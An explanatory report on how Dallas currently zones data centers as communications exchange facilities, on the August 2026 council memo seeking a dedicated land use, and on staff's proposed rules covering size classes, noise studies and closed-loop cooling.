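# The Dallas City Council's proposed data center land use category

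## How Dallas zones data centers now

KERA News' *Dallas could be next Texas city to regulate data center land use* reported that Dallas puts data centers in an existing category, the "communications exchange facility", which developers may build in many parts of the city without asking the city council. On August 11, 2026, five council members signed a memo asking the council to start changing the development code to give data centers their own rules.

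A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. Banks, streaming services and cloud computing companies have relied on data centers for years, and the AI boom has increased demand, according to *Another Data Center Enters the Dallas Pipeline*, an article on the Dallas real estate site CandysDirt.

Developers and officials measure a data center's size by its floor area in square feet or its electrical power in megawatts (MW), which are millions of watts. Floor area is easier to use in a zoning code, but power is a better indication of how much computing the site does and how much electricity it will draw from the grid. No fixed rate converts square feet into megawatts, because some operators use far more power per square foot than others.

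Dallas planning staff have drawn up four classes of data center based on floor area, according to The Dallas Focal's *Dallas Weighs First-Ever Data Center Zoning Rules as Industry Booms* (2026). Data centers of 50,000 square feet or less generally handle one organization's own computing. The second class, from 50,000 to 500,000 square feet, includes most "colocation" centers, whose owners rent space and power to several customers, and most of the larger single-company centers. Very large centers of both kinds make up the third class, which goes up to one million square feet. Nearly all data centers above that size are "hyperscale" sites, which often have several buildings and serve a single cloud or AI company.

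### Districts, uses and permits

A zoning code divides a city into districts. For each district, it lists the permitted types of activity, called land use categories, and the conditions each type must meet. Dallas keeps its lists in the Dallas Development Code, which prohibits any land use it does not designate as permitted (American Legal Publishing online edition). An activity the drafters did not foresee must therefore fit an existing category to have a lawful site in the city.

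City of Dallas' *Background information on GAF (2600 Singleton Blvd) and TAMKO* (2026), a staff memo about two factories, reproduces the list of uses for the industrial/research (IR) district. Offices, post offices and police stations have no tag, so an owner may build one by right, meaning that city staff approve the plans without a vote if they meet the written rules. Warehouses are tagged RAR, for residential adjacency review, which checks how a project affects nearby homes. Truck stops and water treatment plants are tagged SUP, for specific use permit. The council grants an SUP for one use on one site after public hearings, usually with conditions. The district does not allow housing.

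The permit gives a city discretion over individual sites. Bedford, a suburb between Dallas and Fort Worth, is preparing a similar permit for data centers. In KERA News' *Data centers in Bedford?* (2026), a city official named Roy said a permit lets the city require a deeper setback (the gap between a building and the edge of its lot) on a particular site, "instead of just saying, here are the rules, you can build by right". Neighbors also get notice, a comment period and a hearing.

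Dallas has two versions of its zoning rules, Chapter 51 and Chapter 51A. Chapter 51A applies automatically to land that the city has annexed or rezoned since March 1, 1987, according to the applicability clause in Zoneomics' *Dallas City Zoning Code*, an online copy of the code. Chapter 51 still applies to older zoning. Two neighboring lots can therefore fall under different use lists, and changing the rule for data centers across the city requires amending both chapters.

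### The communications exchange facility

Chapter 51 lists the communications exchange facility among the "local utilities", in a section that also covers substations, water wells and cell towers. It defines the use as a facility "for the centralized placement of communications equipment" that stores, houses and routes "voice and data transmissions among communications companies".

The definition fits fairly well for a building where telephone and internet carriers join their networks, such as the Infomart on Stemmons Freeway. It fits less well for a building where a cloud company runs its customers' software or an AI company trains a model. Those buildings mainly process data, which the definition does not mention, and their customers need not be communications companies.

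Staff put data centers in the category because the code had nothing closer. In his August memo, Council Member Chad West called it "the closest land use in the development code" that planners could use, according to *City Hall Roundup*, a CandysDirt column. On his account, the current treatment does not reflect an earlier council's decision that large computing sites belong in office and retail districts.

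The label has large consequences all the same, because the districts come with it. Chapter 51 treats a communications exchange facility as follows:

| District under Chapter 51 | Status of a communications exchange facility |
|---|---|
| Office districts O-2, LO, MO and GO | By right |
| General retail (GR) | By right |
| Light and heavy commercial (LC, HC) | By right |
| Central area and industrial districts | By right |
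| Shopping center (SC) | By right up to 50,000 square feet of floor area; prohibited above that |
| Nonresidential planned development districts | By right where the district allows local utilities |
| Residential planned development districts | Only where the district's own rules name the use |

The council writes a separate set of rules for each planned development district. The list omits ordinary residential districts and the smallest-scale office and retail districts, and the text does not allow data centers there by SUP either. A developer who wanted to build one there would need the council to rezone the land.

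The shopping center cap is the only size limit in the entry. It happens to match the upper limit of staff's smallest size class, so it excludes most commercial data centers from the districts where it applies. Everywhere else in the table, the same use rules apply to a building of one million square feet as to one of 10,000.

Neighboring entries in the same section face stricter rules than data centers do. The "utility services" category, which covers equipment such as pipes, pumps and switching gear, requires a residential adjacency review for most equipment with more than 150 square feet of floor area or more than 10 feet of height. Chapter 51 doesn't require this review for a communications exchange facility. In the general retail district, a single-pole cell tower taller than 65 feet needs an SUP, and the city must send written notice of the hearing to every owner within 500 feet. Neither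 requirement applies to a data center in that district.

The drafters set a few conditions for the category. Unlike other utility structures, its buildings are not exempt from certain height limits. Aboveground fuel tanks may serve only emergency generators, and in nonresidential districts their capacity may not exceed 11,000 gallons unless the owner encloses the tanks or screens them completely from the street and all other properties. The category requires one parking space per 5,000 square feet, but one per 333 square feet for any part of the building used as offices. A 370,000-square-foot facility without offices would need 74 spaces, while the same area of offices would need about 1,100. These ratios show that the drafters expected buildings with a lot of equipment and very few people. The ratios may no longer apply, since Dallas was rewriting its parking rules in 2025.

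The entry doesn't cover noise, cooling water or electricity demand. The city's noise regulations and the code's general rules, including its landscaping and environmental performance standards, still apply, but none of them is specific to data centers.

Chapter 51A has its own version of the rule, in Section 51A-4.212(4), which varies more by district. In the IR list, a note beside "local utilities" says that an SUP or an RAR may be required and cites that section. City of Dallas' *Zoning Use Chart Index*, a summary chart by staff, marks local utilities in the agricultural and single-family districts with a symbol that means "consult the use regulations", and includes a note that the chart is only a guide. The Dallas Focal reports that the current rules broadly permit data centers by right in several industrial, commercial, mixed-use, office and central-area districts. The mixed-use districts,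 where the city expects people to live, are not in the Chapter 51 table. They belong to Chapter 51A, as City of Dallas' *Mixed Use Districts* indicates.

### What a developer must obtain

Local approval of a by-right project is entirely administrative. The developer can ask the city to confirm the land's zoning, then submits plans. The Planning and Development department reviews the plans and inspects the work under Chapters 51, 51A and 52 and the city's construction codes, as the City of Dallas' *2025-2026 Dallas Development Guide* describes. The city issues the permit if the plans comply.

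The written limits that staff check mostly concern a building's size. In the IR district, a building may be up to 200 feet and 15 stories tall, cover up to 80 percent of its lot, and have a total floor area of up to twice the lot's area. A ten-acre lot (435,600 square feet) could therefore hold about 871,000 square feet of data center, well into staff's second-largest size class. The building must stand at least 30 feet back from a residential district next to it or directly across an alley, and any part above 26 feet must stay below an imaginary plane that slopes up from the residential land.

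Dallas also requires a site plan review for developments that will generate at least 6,000 vehicle trips a day and at least 500 a day per acre, according to *Parking Reform Development Code Amendment*, a memo from an assistant city manager to the council (Bentley, 2025). A shopping mall might generate that much traffic, but a data center has few workers and no shoppers. On a 40-acre lot, a data center would need to generate 20,000 trips a day to meet the per-acre test. The code reserves this review for developments with a heavy impact, but the review will almost never apply to a data center, however much power it uses.

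The state regulates several of the matters that worry residents. City of Fort Worth's *Data center development regulations*, a staff presentation, lists energy under the Public Utility Commission of Texas and ERCOT, the operator of the Texas grid, and statewide water planning and air quality under other state agencies. A 2025 state law, SB 6, created a regulatory framework for electricity customers above 75 MW. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott announced a statewide moratorium under which, KERA News reported, the commission and ERCOT must audit a data center project before it moves forward. A project that fails to comply will not get a grid connection. A developer with by-right zoning in Dallas may therefore need clearance from the state but no approval from the city council.

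The council still votes when a developer needs a rezoning, an SUP, or money from the city. Audacy's *Dallas City Council to change agreement as developer scales back* reports that Digital Realty Trust had an incentive agreement with the city for more than $100 million of improvements at a downtown data center. When the project shrank to about $13 million, the council had to consider a new agreement that would remove a tax abatement and lower a grant tied to new jobs. Such a vote determines what the city pays but does not affect the developer's right to build.

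By-right zoning also gives landowners leverage with the city. In 2025 the developer Ray Washburne, frustrated with the city's convention center plans, threatened to sell the former headquarters of the *Dallas Morning News* to a data center company. The city later bought much of the property for $51 million, according to *City Hall Roundup*. It may have done so only because of the convention center, but a threat like Washburne's is more credible when the buyer could get a building permit without a council vote.

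### The Crow Holdings campus

The largest current test of the rule is a campus that Crow Holdings, a Dallas real estate firm, plans for the Stemmons corridor northwest of downtown. On January 20, 2026, the firm announced several buildings on about 40 acres, with up to 245 MW of capacity and their own substation (Crow Holdings, 2026). The first building, with 70 MW of capacity, is due in late 2027 on a vacant lot. A partner, CleanArc Data Centers, will develop and lease it with Crow. The site is attractive because it is close to the Infomart and another hub where networks connect, which cuts the delay in moving data.

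Under the present code, city staff class the data center campus proposed for the Dallas Market Hall site as a communications exchange facility. The land is zoned MU-3, a mixed-use designation, and FOX 4's *Dallas Market Hall could be demolished for data center project* reported that the developers could build there without council approval. City records show requests to confirm the zoning in April and July, and an active building permit for the site that runs through December 2027. These filings may matter if the council changes the rules, since Texas law often lets a developer build under the rules in force when it first applied for a permit.

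No step in this local process involves a decision on the campus's 245 MW. That figure matters only at the state level, where SB 6 sets a threshold of 75 MW. The full campus is more than three times over that threshold, but the first building alone falls just under it.

Crow's January announcement did not mention Market Hall, a privately owned exhibition hall that opened in 1960, and The Real Deal's *Crow Holdings plans data center campus in central Dallas* called the site "long-vacant". But zoning records that FOX 4 later examined show the project extending onto the hall's land. By August 4, the hall had hosted its last event and its owner was considering new uses, according to CoStar News' *Crow Holdings weighs future of storied Market Hall in Dallas* (2026). Demolition looks likely on this evidence, but neither Crow nor CleanArc has announced it, and both declined to comment to FOX 4. The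 rest of the Dallas Market Center wholesale complex, including the World Trade Center, is outside the plan.

### The Equinix building

Equinix, a California company that runs colocation centers, is constructing a single building at 1550 West Mockingbird Lane, on the former site of a two-story office and manufacturing building. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), the project's entry in a state register used to review access for disabled people, describes a four-story, 372,517-square-foot data center with twenty generators. Work was scheduled to start in February 2026 and finish in October 2027.

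Press reports give different costs for the Equinix data center, mostly because the company filed two estimates with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation before work began. The first, filed on November 19, 2025, puts new construction at $542,809,034. The second, filed two days later, puts the interior fit-out of 158,293 square feet on the building's first and second floors at $293,692,007, with work running from September 2027 to March 2028. *Another Data Center Enters the Dallas Pipeline* reported the combined total of $836.5 million. Connect CRE's *Equinix Adding 9th DFW Data Center* gave the $836 million and then described the $293 million as additional, which counts the fit-out twice and would bring the project to about $1.1 billion.

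The zoning requirements for the building depend on its district. In any of the industrial or commercial districts where Chapter 51 allows the use by right, the building's size would not affect whether it is allowed. In a shopping center district, the code would prohibit it outright because it is more than seven times the size cap. In late 2025, the city was reviewing the project's permit applications and site plans through the ordinary administrative process.

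The state filings give the size of the Equinix building only in square feet, and Crow's announcement gives the size of the other project only in megawatts, so those documents don't show which is larger. The Dallas code measures the use only in square feet, so it doesn't account for the difference in power between the two projects.

### How many data centers there are

Published counts of data centers vary widely. Texas had roughly 300 to 537 in August 2026, with at least 248 more planned, according to Texas Tribune figures that KERA News cited. National counts in late 2025 ranged from 4,100 to 5,500, a spread that *Another Data Center Enters the Dallas Pipeline* attributed to differing criteria.

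The Mockingbird Lane site shows how such differences arise. Data Center Map's *Equinix DA12 Campus*, an entry in an industry directory, lists two adjacent four-story buildings, DA12-1 and DA12-2, at $542.8 million and $293.7 million. These amounts match the two state filings, but the state register describes the second project as work inside the first building. The register is better evidence because the owner's representative submitted the filings. A count based on the directory would therefore include one data center too many.

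Even one company's data centers can be hard to count. Trade reports call the new building Equinix's ninth in the Dallas-Fort Worth area, and CandysDirt places seven of the nine in Dallas proper. But Equinix had already claimed nine in the Dallas metropolitan area in an older announcement for its DA11 site. It may have closed or merged some since, or the reports may use a different definition. Planned projects are also hard to count, because a campus like Crow's could count as one data center or as one per building. Data Center Map already lists the campus, under Market Hall's address, with the status "Announced".

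The property firm CBRE tracks the Dallas-Fort Worth data center market in megawatts, which avoids part of this problem. It found that capacity in the first half of 2025 was 47 percent higher than a year earlier. CBRE projected that the market would double by the end of 2026, counting recently completed projects and those under construction.

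## What the five council members asked for and what the council decided

In a memo dated August 11, 2026, five council members asked for a full council vote on whether to begin amending the development code and for city staff to research what the new rules should be. The memo itself did not change any rules, pause any permits or ban anything. Staff had preliminary recommendations ready by early December. No record of a vote has turned up, and it isn't clear whether the council held one.

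### The Environmental Commission's vote in February

In February 2026, six months before the memo, the Dallas Environmental Commission, a city advisory body, voted to begin a formal review of the data center industry, according to Hoodline's *Dallas Data Center Boom Faces Crackdown Over Power and Water Strain* (2026). The commissioners told staff to work with Dallas Water Utilities to measure how much water data centers already use. They also wanted staff to include data centers in the city's wider zoning reform, involve the public, and bring draft code language and policy options to a special planning session. The council could then consider the results.

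The commissioners worried that large server campuses would strain the city's water supply and the electric grid. The Houston Advanced Research Center estimated in a white paper, cited by Hoodline, that Texas data centers use about 25 billion gallons of water a year and could need as much as 161 billion by 2030. Such forecasts are shaky because many data centers did not answer legally required state water surveys. Measuring water use locally would give Dallas firmer numbers. ERCOT projected that data centers would demand about 77,965 MW of electricity in 2030. That is more than 300 times the planned capacity of the Crow campus, so a Dallas zoning rule could affect only a small part of the total.

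Commissioners were also concerned about state enforcement. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which regulates air and water pollution, had a backlog of at least 1,400 enforcement cases, which they gave as a reason for Dallas to write its own rules instead of relying on state permits.

Hoodline labels its article "AI Assisted" and gives no vote count, so its details may be unreliable. Its claim that the vote put Dallas on a "fast track" to policy was too strong, because an advisory commission cannot amend the code and the five council members were still asking the council for a first vote in August. Neither KERA News nor *City Hall Roundup* mentioned the commission when reporting on the memo, so the February vote may have had little influence on the memo.

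On November 2, the city was still preparing to unveil its wider zoning reform plan, which aims to expand housing options and allow more apartments and mixed-use development (Brown, 2026, *Dallas zoning reform plan aims to expand multi-family housing options*). Unlike the commission, the five council members asked for a separate amendment to the existing code. That could be quicker, but if the reform replaces Chapters 51 and 51A, the city will have to carry any new data center rules into the new code.

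### The memo and its signers

Chad West of District 1 filed the memo. *City Hall Roundup* reported that four colleagues signed it with him: Paul Ridley of District 14, Gay Donnell Willis of District 13, Laura Cadena of District 6 and Zarin Gracey of District 3.

The signers' two main reasons were that residents and officials had "growing land use concerns" about the spread of data centers "with very little tailored oversight", and that the rules for communications exchange facilities fell short of what other local governments now had. West went further, telling *City Hall Roundup* that many residents were concerned about energy, water and whether data centers belong in an urban area, and that the city should zone and regulate them "appropriately rather than allowed by right". KERA News reported that he said on social media that he hoped for a code that would give residents and the council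 "more say on if and how data centers are to be built".

*City Hall Roundup* noted that data centers had caused less controversy in Dallas than in several neighboring communities, so public anger doesn't seem to have forced the council to take up the issue.

The request was narrower than West's statements. The signers asked the council to hold a public hearing on whether to authorize a second public hearing, at a later meeting, on amending Chapters 51 and 51A. At the second hearing, the council would consider either amending the existing provisions on communications exchange facilities or creating "a new 'data center' land use with appropriate regulations".

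If the council tightened the existing category, the new rules would also apply to the telephone and internet exchanges that category was written for, unless the council exempted them. With a separate land use, the council could regulate data centers without changing the rules for exchanges.

The signers did not propose any particular rule. The passages the two outlets quoted contain no size limit, minimum distance from homes or SUP requirement. West clearly wanted to end by-right approval in at least some cases, but the council could have authorized the hearing and still left the code unchanged.

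Five members wanted a vote on a land use specific to data centers, as Ruby (2026) accurately reported in the *Dallas Observer* article *Data center bans have been challenged, but Dallas wants more control*. They did not ask for a moratorium, and developers could keep applying for permits under the existing rules. The article's page title, "Dallas joins Fort Worth, Austin in pursuing data center stop", blurred this distinction. Fort Worth's council did start the process for a 90-day moratorium on the same day, according to the City of Fort Worth's *Data Centers*.

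### How five signatures put an item on the agenda

The Dallas City Council consists of the mayor and 14 district members. Under its rules of procedure, any five members or a majority of a council committee can put an item on the agenda. Five members can therefore force a discussion that the mayor or the majority would rather avoid, but they need at least three more votes for a majority of the full council.

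Under a 2017 City of Dallas draft of the rules, the five members sign a memorandum form, and each also dates and initials the draft resolution or ordinance and prints a district number on it. The city secretary date-stamps the form and sends it to the mayor, with copies to the rest of the council, the city manager and the city attorney. The mayor must put the item on an agenda unless one of the five withdraws the request. A request with exactly five signers, like the August memo, therefore needs all five to keep supporting it.

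The timing is less clear. KERA News reported that the signers wanted the item on an agenda within 30 calendar days, and *City Hall Roundup* also expected a hearing within that time. But the 2017 draft makes 30 days a minimum wait, placing the item on the first briefing agenda "at least 30 calendar days after receipt". An older version of the rule, quoted in the Texas attorney general's *Opinion No. DM-473*, has the same minimum but refers to the first voting agenda. The council may have changed the rule since 2017, the signers may have asked for faster treatment than the rule guarantees, or the reporters may have misread a minimum as a deadline.

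The two readings give dates a few weeks apart. The council normally holds briefings on the first and third Wednesdays of each month and votes on the second and fourth, according to the City of Dallas' *Council Agenda* (2026). If the mayor received the memo on August 11, a 30-day minimum would end on September 10, and the next regular briefing and voting meeting would be on September 16 and September 23. If the 30 days were a deadline, the last regular voting meeting before it would be on September 9. On either reading, the item should have come up by late September unless a signer withdrew it or the council postponed it.

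Residents would have had only a few days' notice of the item. In 2025 the Texas Legislature changed the required notice for a city council agenda from 72 hours to three business days, according to City of Dallas' *Amendment to Section 7.11, "Deferral of Agenda Items"* (2026). The city can post an agenda slightly earlier. For example, the city secretary stamped the agenda for Wednesday, February 25, 2026 on the evening of Thursday, February 19.

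### From the authorizing vote to an ordinance

Dallas calls the later hearing an authorized hearing, because the council must first vote to start it. A yes vote commits the city to studying a change and hearing from the public. It does not alter the code. The usual path from there has four further stages, most of which City of Dallas' *Code Amendments* describes:

1. City planning staff research the subject and draft a proposal. They may also meet with residents and the industry.
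2. The Zoning Ordinance Advisory Committee (ZOAC) reviews the proposal in open meetings. Most of the discussion is between staff and committee members, and the chair generally invites public comment at the end. The committee then makes a recommendation to the City Plan Commission.
3. The City Plan Commission holds a public hearing and makes its own recommendation.
4. The city council holds another public hearing and takes the final vote.

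ZOAC and the plan commission can change or slow down a proposal, but only the council can adopt it. The council also strongly influences both bodies through appointments. Under the *Zoning Commission* section of the Dallas city charter, the council appoints the 15 residents who make up the plan commission, and the mayor names the chair with the council's approval. The plan commission appoints ZOAC.

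Routine amendments go through the same stages. In 2026, Dallas city staff proposed deleting a rule that stops people from selling products at a home business, because a new state law had overridden it. Although the state had more or less dictated this small change, staff still asked ZOAC to forward the amendment to the plan commission with a recommendation.

A plan commission vote against a proposal can raise the number of council votes it needs. Under one article of the City of Dallas code, if the commission recommends against a change to that article, the change needs the votes of three-fourths of the council's members. On a 15-member council, that means 12 votes instead of eight. This rule may not apply to the use regulations that govern data centers. If it does, four members could block a change that the commission opposed.

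A code amendment can also begin without the council's authorizing vote. The plan commission and city staff can request one themselves, and members of the public can apply for one. With five signatures, a minority of the council can get a public council vote, but staff do not necessarily need that vote before they work on a proposal.

### How long an amendment takes

The city's attempt to rewrite its digital billboard rules shows how slow an authorized hearing can be. City of Dallas' *Authorized hearing* gives this schedule:

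| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 12, 2023 | Staff brief a council committee |
| August 23, 2023 | Council votes to start the authorized hearing |
| June 4, 2024 | Staff meet with the billboard industry |
| July 9, 2024 | Staff hold a public meeting, and the comment period opens |
| December 2, 2024 | Staff meet with the industry again and have a draft ordinance |
| No date set | Advisory committee on sign districts |
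| No date set | City Plan Commission |
| No date set | City council |

More than 15 months after the council's vote on billboards, staff had drafted an amendment, but the city had not scheduled it for any of the three bodies that still had to consider it. The billboard amendment may be unusually slow because it affects valuable existing signs and an organized industry, but data centers also have an organized industry, and more money is at stake.

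Staff have so far worked faster on data centers than on billboards. They had preliminary recommendations for data centers less than four months after the memo. For billboards, more than nine months passed between the council's vote and the first industry meeting on the schedule.

The council can also delay an amendment late in the process, after it reaches the agenda. In December 2023, it postponed one on day care centers by nine weeks, to February 14, 2024, for more outreach and more data on demand. Staff set up a web page, briefed the city's Senior Affairs Commission and ran two listening sessions that drew about 80 people, according to the City of Dallas's *DCA223-002(SM) Development Code Amendment for Adult Day Care Facility, Child-Care Facility* (2024). Like the proposed data center change, that amendment covered both Chapter 51 and Chapter 51A.

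The day care sessions also suggest what the council may hear about data centers. Some opponents felt that the SUP process was their only chance to stop a day care from opening in their neighborhood. People who live near a site where a data center is allowed by right don't have that chance now, which is close to West's complaint about the current code.

A slow process tends to favor developers who already have a site, because they can file under the existing rules while the city studies new ones. The companies behind the Market Hall project may have done this with their filings in the spring and summer.

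### No record of the authorizing vote

The council's annotated agendas give the outcome beside each item, so they should show the result of any vote on the five members' request. The latest one found, City of Dallas' *Annotated Council Agenda* (2026) for June 10, predates the memo by two months. No minutes or news reports of an authorizing vote between August and early December have turned up either.

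The council may have approved the request, rejected it, postponed it or never taken it up. The city may have published a record that is hard to find. This report has no basis for giving a date or vote count, or for naming any member who opposed the request or tried to change it.

The staff recommendations do not establish whether the council voted on the request. In addition to their request to the council, the five signers wrote that they were "asking staff to research best city planning and development practices" and to recommend how the code should change. Staff may have acted on that alone. The Dallas Focal reported that the memo directed staff to do the research, which would also explain their work without a council vote.

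The December committee briefing does not prove that the council had already voted. In the billboard case, staff briefed a committee ten weeks before the council authorized the hearing. The data center proposal could be following the same order, with the authorizing vote still to come.

The Dallas Focal called the December briefing the city's "first formal step" toward regulating data centers. This is weak evidence that the council had not authorized a hearing in the fall, because a reporter could easily leave out a procedural vote, and the description also leaves out the Environmental Commission's vote in February.

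### The December 7 committee briefing

The council's Economic Development Committee was due to receive the preliminary recommendations, which would create a dedicated category for data centers, at 3 p.m. on Monday, December 7, 2026. The committee had not scheduled a vote on adopting them, and only the full council can amend the development code.

A briefing lets council members question staff and ask for changes before the proposal goes to ZOAC and the plan commission. If a majority of the committee wants a council vote, it can use the same agenda rule the five signers used. The Dallas Focal gave no date for a final vote on the code changes. The current by-right rules stay in force until that vote.

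## What the proposed data center category would require

Dallas planning staff recommend a new land use called a "Data and Communications Exchange Facility". Its rules would depend on a project's floor area and type of site. Some data centers would face no new requirements, while others would need noise studies and a cooling system that uses little or no water. Staff also want buffers between data centers and neighborhoods. The Dallas Focal's *Dallas Weighs First-Ever Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the recommendations. The city's own briefing slides have not been found.

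### The definition and the crypto exclusion

The new use would cover facilities that use specialized computer equipment "primarily to store, process and distribute large amounts of digital data". Their customers would be businesses, governments or cloud service providers. This definition fits a modern data center much better than the current one.

The word "primarily" should keep an ordinary server room out of the category, since a hospital with a room full of servers is still mainly a hospital. "Large amounts" is harder to apply because staff would have to decide how much data is large. The City of Little Rock (2026) used numbers for a similar purpose, defining an "accessory data center" as one that occupies between 10,000 and 25,000 square feet, draws no more than 5 MW from the grid and supports a main use under the same ownership.

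The name suggests that staff want one category for both data centers and telephone and internet exchanges. If so, the size classes might exempt small exchanges from the added standards. It isn't clear whether the old category would remain alongside the new one.

Staff would exclude cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete to solve numerical puzzles and earn new coins, from the category. Because Dallas prohibits unlisted uses, this would effectively ban mining unless a company could fit its operation into another category.

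The exclusion could be hard to enforce because mining and AI computing need similar buildings, power connections and cooling. Core Scientific, which runs a large data center in Denton, switched from mining to AI computing, according to KERA News' *Denton moves toward data center moratorium; City Council weighs stricter development rules*. An owner in Dallas could switch from AI computing to mining without changing the outside of the building, and the city might not find out unless inspectors looked at the equipment.

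### Size classes and types of site

Staff's four size classes divide at 50,000, 500,000 and one million square feet of floor area. Staff also distinguish four types of development, which have these meanings in ordinary planning usage:

- Adaptive reuse is the conversion of an existing building, such as an empty office block.
- Infill is construction on vacant or underused land in a built-up area.
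- Brownfield redevelopment is the reuse of land that earlier activity has contaminated or may have contaminated.
- Greenfield construction takes place on land that nobody has built on.

A city might reasonably treat adaptive reuse and greenfield construction differently. Adaptive reuse can fill a building that has lost its tenants, while greenfield construction takes up open land and may need new roads and pipes. City of Minneapolis' *Data centers* lists the reuse of empty offices and commercial buildings among the things that city wants to explore as it rewrites its rules.

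Four sizes and four types make sixteen combinations. The table gives only the general scheme because no list was found showing how staff would treat each combination.

| Treatment | Projects it would cover |
|---|---|
| By right with no added standards | Some combinations of size and type |
| Noise studies and low-water cooling | The other combinations |
| Rule for land beside homes | Property that abuts a residential zoning district |
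| Specific use permit | No such requirement reported |

The Dallas Focal distinguishes data centers that would still be allowed by right from those that would have to meet additional standards. But a project can face additional standards and still be allowed by right if city staff check the noise studies and cooling plans themselves. Written standards alone could make data centers less disruptive to their neighbors, but they would not give residents and the council the say that Chad West wanted.

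The four types of site also overlap. The land under the Equinix project once held an office and manufacturing building, so a similar project could count as infill, brownfield redevelopment or both. Crow's campus combines a vacant lot with land that now holds an exhibition hall. If the rules are easier for one type than another, developers will argue for the easier one, and the ordinance will need a way to classify sites that fit more than one type.

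### Why floor area is an imperfect measure

Floor area does not predict a data center's noise or cooling needs well, because both depend mainly on how much electricity the computers use. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove.

Other governments have tried defining data centers by power demand. An amendment in Montgomery County Council's *Data Centers Five potential amendments for ZTA 1 26*, from Maryland, would define a data center as a building or group of buildings with an electricity demand above 20 MW. Crow's first building, at 70 MW, would be at more than three times that threshold, regardless of its floor area. However, a developer can start below a power threshold and expand later.

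Dallas would have a similar problem with expansion under a floor-area rule, because an owner could replace old servers with newer ones that draw several times as much power in the same space. The building would stay in its size class but need more cooling, and it might make more noise. The city could require a new noise study whenever an owner adds major cooling equipment or generators.

A project's class also depends on whether the city counts each building separately or the whole campus together. Three buildings of 450,000 square feet each would fall in the class for most colocation centers if counted separately, but their combined 1.35 million square feet would put them in the hyperscale class. Staff describe hyperscale sites as often having several buildings, which suggests that they mean to count the campus. The ordinance would still have to cover campuses built in phases or divided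 among several lots.

### The noise studies

Data centers need fans, pumps and often chillers (large refrigeration machines), which make noise day and night. Diesel or gas generators add more noise during tests and power cuts.

Under staff's recommendations, a developer subject to the added standards would have to conduct a 72-hour noise study before development and another study afterward to show that the data center complies with the city's noise regulations. The first study would help the city distinguish the data center's noise from traffic and other existing sounds.

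The most common complaint is about a low hum. Kasey Fowler-Finn, a biologist at Saint Louis University, said that low-frequency noise from large cooling systems travels farther and is more noticeable than the high-frequency noise many ordinances address (Freedman, 2026, *4.5-foot-thick walls needed to absorb data center noise*). Fowler-Finn estimated that walls would need to be 4.5 feet thick to absorb the low-frequency noise and, because such walls are impractical, recommended setbacks of at least 1,500 feet.

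That is one researcher's estimate, and the right distance will vary with the equipment and the land. But basic physics supports the concern. A hum at 63 hertz (63 vibrations a second) has waves about 18 feet long, which pass around fences and through light walls more easily than the short waves of a high-pitched whine.

The usual way of measuring noise can understate a hum. Many noise rules use A-weighted decibels, which discount low frequencies because human ears are less sensitive to them. The discount is about 26 decibels at 63 hertz, so a hum at that frequency with a physical level of 85 decibels would register as about 59. If Mesquite used the A-weighted scale, the hum would pass the 65-decibel limit reported in KERA News' *Mesquite City Council wants tighter regulations for future data centers* (2026). People nearby might still find it hard to live with, especially at night, when other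 sounds fade.

Residents near a Microsoft data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, sued in late July 2026, the month after it began operating, over a low hum that they allege is hard to measure and is lowering the value of their homes. Freedman (2026), in *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances*, counted at least six lawsuits over noise and other effects of data center operations in the first eight months of 2026. Courts have yet to decide these allegations, but the lawsuits suggest that complying with a noise ordinance may not satisfy the neighbors.

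The follow-up study can protect residents only as well as the noise regulations it relies on. If those regulations give too little weight to low frequencies, a data center could pass the study and still keep people awake. Staff could fix this by requiring separate low-frequency measurements in both studies.

Timing could also weaken the follow-up study. A new data center often opens with only some of its computers installed. Equinix, for example, plans to keep fitting out two floors for months after it finishes its building. A study done soon after a similar site opens would miss the cooling equipment for those floors, and a winter study would miss the hot months, when fans and chillers work hardest. A study might also miss generator tests unless the rules required one during the measurements.

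By that time the developer would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the building. The city could demand quieter fans, screens around the equipment or limits on generator tests, but it would have trouble closing the site. Staff would have more leverage if they had a forecast of the finished building's noise before the city issued a permit. The baseline study may include such a forecast, but the public description mentions only a "predevelopment noise study".

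### A small data center in Joppa

The size classes could exempt some loud data centers from the noise standard. In September 2026, residents of Joppa, a neighborhood in southern Dallas, complained about a new data center there. *'Slap in the face'* (Arauz Peña, 2026) described a row of mechanical boxes around a fenced area of about 900 square feet and compared the noise to a jet about to take off.

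That installation takes up less than 2 percent of the floor area allowed in staff's smallest class. If the city exempted every data center under 50,000 square feet from the added standards, a similar project could open in Joppa without a noise study. The general noise regulations would apply, but residents would have to complain after the equipment was running.

The Joppa case is strong evidence against using size alone to decide which data centers must study noise. A small data center can have its cooling equipment outdoors and close to homes, while a much larger one can keep most of its machinery behind walls or in the middle of a big lot. A rule based on distance to the nearest home would cover the Joppa installation more reliably.

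### Cooling and water

Data centers subject to the added standards would also need closed-loop cooling or an alternative that uses no water. This requirement responds to the fear that AI data centers will use up scarce water. The Houston Advanced Research Center's estimates of data center water use in Texas, cited by Hoodline, work out to about 68 million gallons a day now and up to about 440 million by 2030.

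Texas had between 300 and 537 data centers in August, so present water use averages between 47 million and 83 million gallons a year for each one. This average is a rough guide, because a few very large sites probably use much of the total. Hoodline does not say whether the total includes water that power plants use to generate the data centers' electricity. A cooling standard in Dallas would not directly affect that water.

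Denton city staff compared the water use of different cooling systems:

| Cooling system | Water use |
|---|---|
| Closed-loop | 3 million to 5 million gallons at one time, and 60,000 to 100,000 gallons a year |
| Direct evaporative | 3.6 million to 1.6 billion gallons |
| Indirect evaporative | 151.9 million to 4.9 billion gallons |

The large figure for closed-loop cooling appears to be the amount of water needed to fill the system. After that, the operator only tops it up, and several decades of topping up would use about as much water as the original fill. The figures for evaporative cooling are presumably annual, although KERA News does not give a period.

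Evaporative systems use so much more water because they remove heat by turning water into vapor, which drifts away. Direct systems blow outside air through wet material and into the computer rooms. Indirect systems keep the damp air separate and use it to cool the air or liquid that serves the computers.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the spread in Denton's figures could come from differences in data center size. A gallon of water carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat when it evaporates, so a data center that ran at 1 MW all year and removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 3.5 million gallons, close to the bottom of the range for direct systems. At 70 MW, the capacity of Crow's first building, the total would be about 245 million gallons. Real systems use less water in cool weather, when outside air can provide some of the cooling.

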